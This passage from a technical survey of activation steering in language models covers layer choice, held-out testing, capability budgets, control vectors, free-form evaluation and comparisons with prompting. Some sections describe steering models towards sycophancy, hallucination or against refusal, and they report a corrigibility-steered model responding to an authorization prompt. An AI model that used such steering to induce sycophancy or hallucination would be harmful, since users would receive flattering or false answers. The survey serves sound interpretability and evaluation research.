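*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* divides the rise in the target's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, steering between two classes of animal raised the target's probability by 0.13 and caused a KL divergence of 0.010 on the unrelated prompts. Steering between continents raised it by 0.20 but caused a KL divergence of 0.059, so the animal vector scored about four times as high despite its smaller effect. The animal vector was about half as long, and over 27 concepts vector length had a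 rank correlation of 0.96 with the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. When layers differ mainly in the length of their vectors, this ratio tends to favour the layer with the shortest vector, even if its effect is too small to be useful.

### Late layers for facts, middle layers for behaviours

For steering facts in Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were 22 to 24 of 26, whereas Raj's best layers for steering behaviours were mostly around the middle. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests the common habit of steering at the middle layer. In Gemma, steering at the middle layer (13) raised the target's probability by no more than 0.006 for any of the five kinds of prompt. Steering from London towards Paris at that layer left the text unchanged, while at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

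The paper explains this with three stages. In the first, the model doesn't yet represent the answer, so no steering can work. In the second, it represents the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode, so steering with a difference of averages fails. In the third, the answer lines up with the output matrix and steering works. To detect the second stage, the experimenters trained a small network to correct each layer's activation before applying the output matrix. On sequences such as days of the week, the network found the right answer for 91% of prompts at layer 5, whereas the logit lens found none until layer 18. On this account, refusal is different because its direction is already clear by the middle of the model. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, that direction separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.8% accuracy at the middle layer, and steering worked from there to the end.

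This explanation uses a different standard of evidence for each case. For facts, it relies on the output matrix, and separation between groups counts as uninformative. For refusal, it relies on that separation, measured along the steering direction rather than along whatever direction a classifier can find.

Differences in how researchers measure success may explain more of the conflict. In the tests of facts, the target is always the same token, such as "Paris", so a vector near the output can pass by raising that token's logit everywhere. In Raj's tests of behaviours, the matching answer is (A) in some questions and (B) in others. A vector at the last layer raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by nearly the same amount in every question, so if the letters are balanced, it helps on half the questions and hurts equally on the rest. To succeed, the vector has to be added early enough for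 later layers to compute which letter matches the behaviour in each question. Steering at late layers would therefore fail this test even if those layers represented sycophancy perfectly.

Steering at a middle layer can also work for single words. When 19 models were steered with vectors from the averaged Jacobian, steering just past the middle worked for most words in every model. The failures at Gemma's middle layer involved vectors made by subtracting averages and added at their original length. A longer vector, or one designed for the layers above, might have worked there. Results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also suggest that fitting the vector to the layer helps, since vectors trained for individual layers by reinforcement learning gave similar accuracy at nearly every layer.

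### Reading from one layer and adding to another

In most experiments, researchers add the vector at the layer where they computed it. They can also record activations at one layer and steer another, because the residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer.

McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B Instruct at layer 33 using directions from a layer 50 autoencoder, because the results there were better and easier to interpret. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it, which would help in a study of how models recover from steering. They also warn that choosing the layer after seeing the results could bias those results.

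This result is somewhat surprising, because directions change between layers. In the Qwen experiments with trained vectors, the shift that started at layer 10 had almost nothing in common with the vector trained at layer 19. One direction transferred across 17 layers, but others may not.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) treat the layer to read and the layer to steer as separate choices. For each vector they searched over both layers and the steering strength. They also compared texts and positions for reading the activations. The table shows how often the steered responses were both readable and on target, averaged over three models and four types of steering task.

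| Text the model read | Position of the activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | Last token | 0.48 |
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | Average of all tokens | 0.33 |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | Average of all tokens | 0.43 |
| Prompt and an answer showing the behaviour | Last token | 0.25 |
| Only the answer | Last token | 0.22 |
| Only the answer | Average of all tokens | 0.20 |

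The best vectors came from activations just before the model began to answer, and the worst came from answers that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from a model that is about to do something. They also tested tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the work is finished once the answer appears. Vectors taken just before the answer steered far better than those taken from text that included it.

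Even at the best position, the activations contain information unrelated to the behaviour, such as the chat format and the last question. Ye and colleagues removed it by subtracting the activations from a prompt with the same final question and half-written answer but without the earlier instructions and examples. In Gemma 2 9B, averaged vectors made this way had a success rate of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary contrast with opposite examples.

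Robertson and colleagues found the reverse for their concepts, with vectors averaged over the response steering better than vectors from the end of the prompt. The two studies used different concepts, graders and ways of building the contrast, so the position to read from is probably another setting to test. In a 32-layer model, a full search over the layer to read from and the layer to steer would cover 1,024 pairs before testing different strengths. This is a practical reason why most researchers use the same layer for both.

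### Steering several layers at once

A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, so researchers who steer several layers usually rank the layers once and take the top few. With TopoSteer's ranking, steering three layers instead of one raised the average probability of the matching answer from 72.8% to 80.5% in Llama 3B and from 83.4% to 85.9% in Llama 8B. The extra layers made almost no difference in the two larger Qwen models. In Qwen 3B they lowered the probability from 64.9% to 61.1%, which is worse than no steering.

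Steering more layers also increases the total push. If three layers add similar vectors at the same α, the shifts accumulate in the residual stream, and the result resembles steering one layer about three times as hard. For small pushes, the KL divergence could then be about nine times as large. Comparing one layer with three at a fixed α therefore changes both the number of layers and the total steering strength. Dividing α by the number of layers, or tuning it separately for each setup, would make the comparison fairer.

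Experimenters normally compute all the vectors on the unsteered model, but steering an early layer changes the activations that reach later ones, so the vectors for those layers can also become outdated. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and the ranking on the partly steered model before each addition. With TopoSteer, this changed the results by less than one point for two layers and by at most 2.4 points for three, with no consistent gain, and it required new recordings for each layer.

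*Selective Steering* (2026) chooses how many layers to steer based on the data. At each layer, it projects the average activation of each of two groups onto a steering direction, and it steers the layer only if the two projections have opposite signs. For example, it would steer a layer with projections of 2 and −1 but not one with 3 and 1, so it can skip a layer where the groups are further apart than at a layer it steers. It rotates the activations without changing their length, so steering many layers doesn't steadily lengthen the residual stream, as repeatedly adding a vector can.

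## Testing a chosen layer and strength

The best layer's score in a scan is partly due to luck. Suppose steering has no effect at any of 32 layers, and the model gives the matching answer half the time. With 50 questions per layer, the measured rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 65% on average. On 50 new questions, it would score about 50% on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because experimenters use the same questions at every layer, which makes the errors partly correlated. Trying several strengths at each layer increases the inflation.

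### Separate data for each choice

To avoid this problem, Raj divided the questions for each behaviour into three sets and used them in a fixed order:

1. Build the steering vectors from the first set, which has between 204 and 900 questions depending on the behaviour.
2. Choose the layer on the second set (68 to 300 questions), using only the effect on behaviour.
3. Keep that layer and choose the strength, using the second set together with questions from three general benchmarks.
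4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength.
5. Test the frozen setting on the third set and on new questions from the same benchmarks. If it fails, record the failure and stop.

The last rule matters because an experimenter who replaces a failed setting with the runner-up and tests it on the same questions is using the test data to choose the setting. Any success is then the best of several attempts, as in the original scan.

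In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used a similar division to compare five steering methods on harmful answers, bias and hallucination. They built vectors from 40% of each dataset, chose settings on 10% and tested on the other 50%. They also measured ten behaviours they did not steer, such as sycophancy and moral judgement. The intended effects and side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

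A small test set limits what the results can show, even when the data is split well. Hundia and colleagues tested their multiple-choice settings on 50 questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards sycophancy at the layer with the highest d′ lowered the rate of matching answers from 0.86 to 0.82, a difference of two questions.

### Budgets for lost capability

A setting that changes the target behaviour may also make the model worse at other things, so Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). For each strength, Raj calculated the change in accuracy on each benchmark with a 95% confidence interval. A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of all three intervals was within the allowed loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, an estimated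 change of −1 point with an interval from −2.2 to 0.2 would meet the 3-point limit but not the 1-point limit.

Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behaviour, or an α of 0 if no other strength qualified. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 combinations at each budget. A setting passed the final test if its effect on behaviour was still clearly above zero and its losses on new benchmark questions were still within the budget.

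| Budget | Settings with α other than 0 | Survived | Share of those settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Across the 109 different settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the test questions. Luck in choosing the layer therefore added almost nothing to the average gain, probably because Raj compared steered and unsteered probabilities on the same questions, which removes much of the noise.

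Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability test. Of the 24 settings, 23 kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine stayed within the budget on new questions. This may be partly because the rule favours strong steering and so tends to select settings that only just qualified. The confidence intervals are also wide for a 1-point limit. If steering changed 6% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the net loss would be zero, but the lower end of the interval would still be more than 1 point below zero. Raj accepts that the low survival rate may partly reflect how cautious the test is.

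Steering that stayed within the budget on three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by an average of 6.63%, or about 0.064 nats of extra loss per token. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. Each GSM8K test had 64 questions, and the decrease was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 conditions, but stronger steering tended to do more damage on both measures. The three benchmarks may not have revealed the drop on GSM8K because they don't require the model to write anything, whereas a GSM8K solution runs over many steered tokens.

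New questions from the same dataset are also an easier test than questions on a new subject. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. Steering moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions, and clearly in nine. Vectors that worked on their own subject kept a median of 46.5% of their effect on the other subject.

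### Three kinds of control vector

Any sufficiently strong disturbance might change the answers, so a large effect on new data doesn't show that the vector works because it represents the intended behaviour. Raj compared each of the 109 settings with 60 control vectors, 20 of each of three kinds.

- A random vector of the same length, added with the same α. If it has less effect than the real vector, the length of the push alone can't explain the result.
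- A vector from shuffled labels. For each pair of training examples, Raj swapped the two labels with a probability of one half, averaged the differences as usual and rescaled the result to the original length. This control tests whether the effect could come from the examples or the recording procedure without the correct labels.
- A random vector tuned to cause the same off-target KL. Raj adjusted its strength until the average KL(base‖steered) on 48 questions about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's. It tests whether any vector that disturbed unrelated predictions as much would have done the same.

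The third control is stricter than the first because two vectors of equal length can change predictions by very different amounts. Raj found a matching strength in 94.7% of attempts.

| Control | Average gain from control vectors | Settings where the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

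The averages in the middle column would be near zero even if individual control vectors had large effects, so the three comparisons with the real vectors' average gain of 0.124 are less decisive than they seem. A random vector is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, and for small pushes the two effects cancel in the average. The same is true of shuffled labels.

The last column is more informative. With 20 controls, beating the 97.5th percentile means beating at least 19 of them. The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, although the KL-matched ones were meant to be the strictest test. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the real vector passed the comparison with shuffled vectors in only 53% of settings.

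### Why shuffled labels are a difficult control

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, examined how such controls work. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a CAA vector against sycophancy, and measured how far it moved the logit gap between two answers on 128 questions. They adjusted every vector, real or control, to cause an off-target KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts. Fixing this KL, written κ, also fixes α, so for a small push the change in the score is about

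√(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀGv)

where g is the gradient of the score and G is the matrix from *FishBack* that gives the KL of a small push. Vectors then differ only in how efficiently they raise the score for the same disturbance to other predictions.

The real vector moved the gap by 4.23 on average, and its opposite moved it by −3.90. The table compares the real vector with 320 controls of each kind. The second kind are random vectors restricted to the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most.

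| Control | 95th percentile of the control effects | Controls that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Controls with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 before seeing the results, so the real vector failed the test against the shuffled controls. But the four controls that beat the real vector were nearly copies of it, with cosine similarities to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

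This happens because shuffling doesn't remove the direction that the pairs share. In the extreme case where every pair gives the same difference d, swapping some labels changes the average to a multiple of d or −d. After rescaling, every shuffled vector is either the real vector or its exact opposite. Real pairs agree less than this, and Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosine similarities from how closely they agree:

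A = (typical size of each pair's difference along the average direction) / (typical size of the whole difference)

Here "typical size" means the root mean square. For this vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that standard deviation. The control is therefore weakest as a comparison when the pairs agree most, which is also when Braun found steering most reliable.

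The shuffled controls can still give a valid statistical test, provided the two labels in each pair would be interchangeable if the vector had no connection to the behaviour. But they can't show how the vector compares with directions unrelated to it. Luo and colleagues recommend that papers report A and the similarities between the controls and the real vector.

Ordinary random vectors are almost perpendicular to the real vector, so beating them shows only that the real vector does better than unrelated directions. In this experiment they still produced 26.5% of its effect on average. Controls with a cosine similarity to the real vector of about 0.3 produced 73%, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. Only four of the 960 controls did better than the real vector at the same size of disturbance, but many loosely similar directions did nearly as well. These results are for one behaviour at one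 layer of one model.

Raj's random controls had almost no average effect, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the 26.5%. Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour, and counted movement in the intended direction as a gain. A general disturbance that always moved answers the same way would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so it would cancel out in the average.

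### Mixed verdicts from one vector

Luo and colleagues also required the vector not to do badly on its worst questions. They took the seventh-smallest of the 128 changes, which was −1.5, and compared it with the same figure for each control. The real vector failed this comparison against all three kinds of control, so it failed the test as a whole. They don't treat this failure as evidence that the vector has no effect, because they hadn't established how often this part of the test would detect a vector that worked.

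They did check that a vector could pass. One that steered towards French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one that steered against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen. None of the three passes was robust to slightly relaxing the assumption that the labels are interchangeable.

On a new set of 1,024 fact-checking questions, steering against sycophancy moved the logit gap reliably in Qwen but not in DeepSeek, and it moved the gap the wrong way in Gemma 3 27B. It didn't reliably improve accuracy in any of the three models.

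Luo and colleagues tested steering on 64 facts, each with two prompts, one in which the user claimed something false and one in which the user stated the truth. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve the score when the user is wrong without lowering it when the user is right. They scored two models in two ways each, and steering improved the score for mistaken users in all four cases. In three of them, it also lowered the score for correct users by more than the allowed margin. This suggests that the vector mostly made the models disagree with the user, which a test with only mistaken users would not have shown.

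### From one token to a whole answer

Most of these scores come from a single prediction between two answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, warned that such scores might not carry over to ordinary text. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and told it that its developers wanted to make its tone more formal. When the prompt listed two options, the model chose to authorize the change, but when the prompt listed none, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

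A single written answer can also make steering seem to have failed when it had an effect. Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-sightedness and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the deciding token, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and most of the other likely tokens were short-sighted. The unsteered model's top tokens were "option", "latter" and "wait". With another random draw, the steered model might well have chosen to take the car now.

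They therefore proposed replaying fixed answers through the model and measuring how steering changes the likelihood of each. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one answer showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. The short-sightedness vector made both kinds of answer less likely, and the corrigibility vector had erratic effects. Because GPT-4 wrote the answers, some of the change may reflect how steering affects the likelihood of text in that model's style.

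Raj tested free writing directly with 24 prompts per behaviour in each of four models, at the settings chosen under the 3-point budget. A language model graded each response from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour and was not told which model wrote it or whether it was steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
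| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering towards refusal didn't increase it. Hallucination rose in both directions, possibly because steering either way made the model's recall slightly worse.

These averages leave out some of the worst responses. In 12 of the 288 groups of three responses, at least one response had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole group before grading. All 12 groups came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and seven of them were from the 24 prompts where it was steered away from refusal.

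Hundia and colleagues were much more successful at making the same model hallucinate, raising its score for free-form answers from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. They built their vector from complete responses instead of answer letters, allowed strengths up to 10 instead of 2, and set no limit on the loss of other abilities. However, they rejected settings that produced too much broken text, because a grader can mistake nonsense for hallucination. So Raj's result is better evidence about gentle steering with a vector from answer letters than about whether steering can make a model hallucinate.

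A method for checking individual answers also did not carry over reliably from multiple-choice to free-form answers. Hundia and colleagues ran the unsteered model over each steered answer and checked which side of the midpoint between the two training groups its activation fell on. For three of the five behaviours, this identified almost perfectly whether a multiple-choice answer matched the behaviour. For free-form answers, its accuracy varied widely between models, behaviours and ways of building the vector.

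Longer text also gives the model more chances to return to the question. McKenzie and colleagues found that telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of steered responses in which it restarted, from 7.4% to 31.7%. A vector that works with a bare prompt may therefore have less effect under a system prompt that tells the model to stay on task.

Scores on single predictions can rank models wrongly. In Luo and colleagues' test with mistaken and correct users, only Qwen had passed, and only on one of the two scores. But when the models wrote their own answers and three people rated them, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts for mistaken users by 17 points without a clear loss for correct users, while Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points. Nearly all the answers hit a limit of 64 tokens, so this is weak evidence about long responses.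 The automatic grader's agreement with the human raters was 0.56, below the minimum of 0.80 set beforehand. Raj didn't compare the grader in the free-writing test with human raters.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A steering effect that passes all these tests may still not be worth using if a short instruction does better. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with alternatives, including prompting, on 500 concepts, mostly topics and kinds of text, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models answered ordinary instructions while the researchers used each method to bring in a concept. A language model then scored each answer's use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency as 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets 0.

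For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of ten instructions and reported the score on the other half. The averages were:

| Method | Overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 |
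| ReFT-r1 (single trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest, and the difference of averages, the kind of vector that CAA uses, scored about a quarter as high. Wu and colleagues fixed two layers per model and didn't scan for the best one, which may have lowered the steering scores. They list jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting and fine-tuning, but the benchmark doesn't test whether steering resists them better.

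Newer steering methods can express a concept more strongly than a prompt, but every method that did so in a 2026 comparison also caused more side effects overall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured a wider set of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, as changes on scales from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained method that steers every layer and adjusts the strength at each token.

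| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance to the instruction, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Most methods carried the concepts over to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts fairly well, but the side effects usually grew. For the difference of averages, the loss of relevance more than doubled. Testing side effects in one language can therefore underestimate them in others.

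Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than they should. The bias favours methods with many strengths to choose from, such as steering, over prompting, which had only one setting. Their conclusion that steering doesn't beat prompting is therefore more convincing. Steering does offer finer control, because an experimenter can adjust its strength gradually.

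### Checking a published claim

These questions help in judging a paper that reports a successful steering vector:

1. Did the researchers choose the layer and strength before seeing the results they report? If the paper shows a scan and quotes the best layer's score from the same questions, they chose afterwards.
2. How many settings did they try, on how many questions, and what did they do when a setting failed?
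3. Did any of the tests for lost abilities require the model to write a long answer?
4. Did the control vectors cause the same off-target KL, and does the paper show the spread of their effects and how similar they are to the real vector?
5. Did the test include cases where the steered behaviour would be a mistake, such as disagreeing with a user who is right?
6. Did the model write its own answers, did people check the automatic grader, and how did the researchers count answers that broke down or never ended?
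7. How well did a plain instruction do on the same test?
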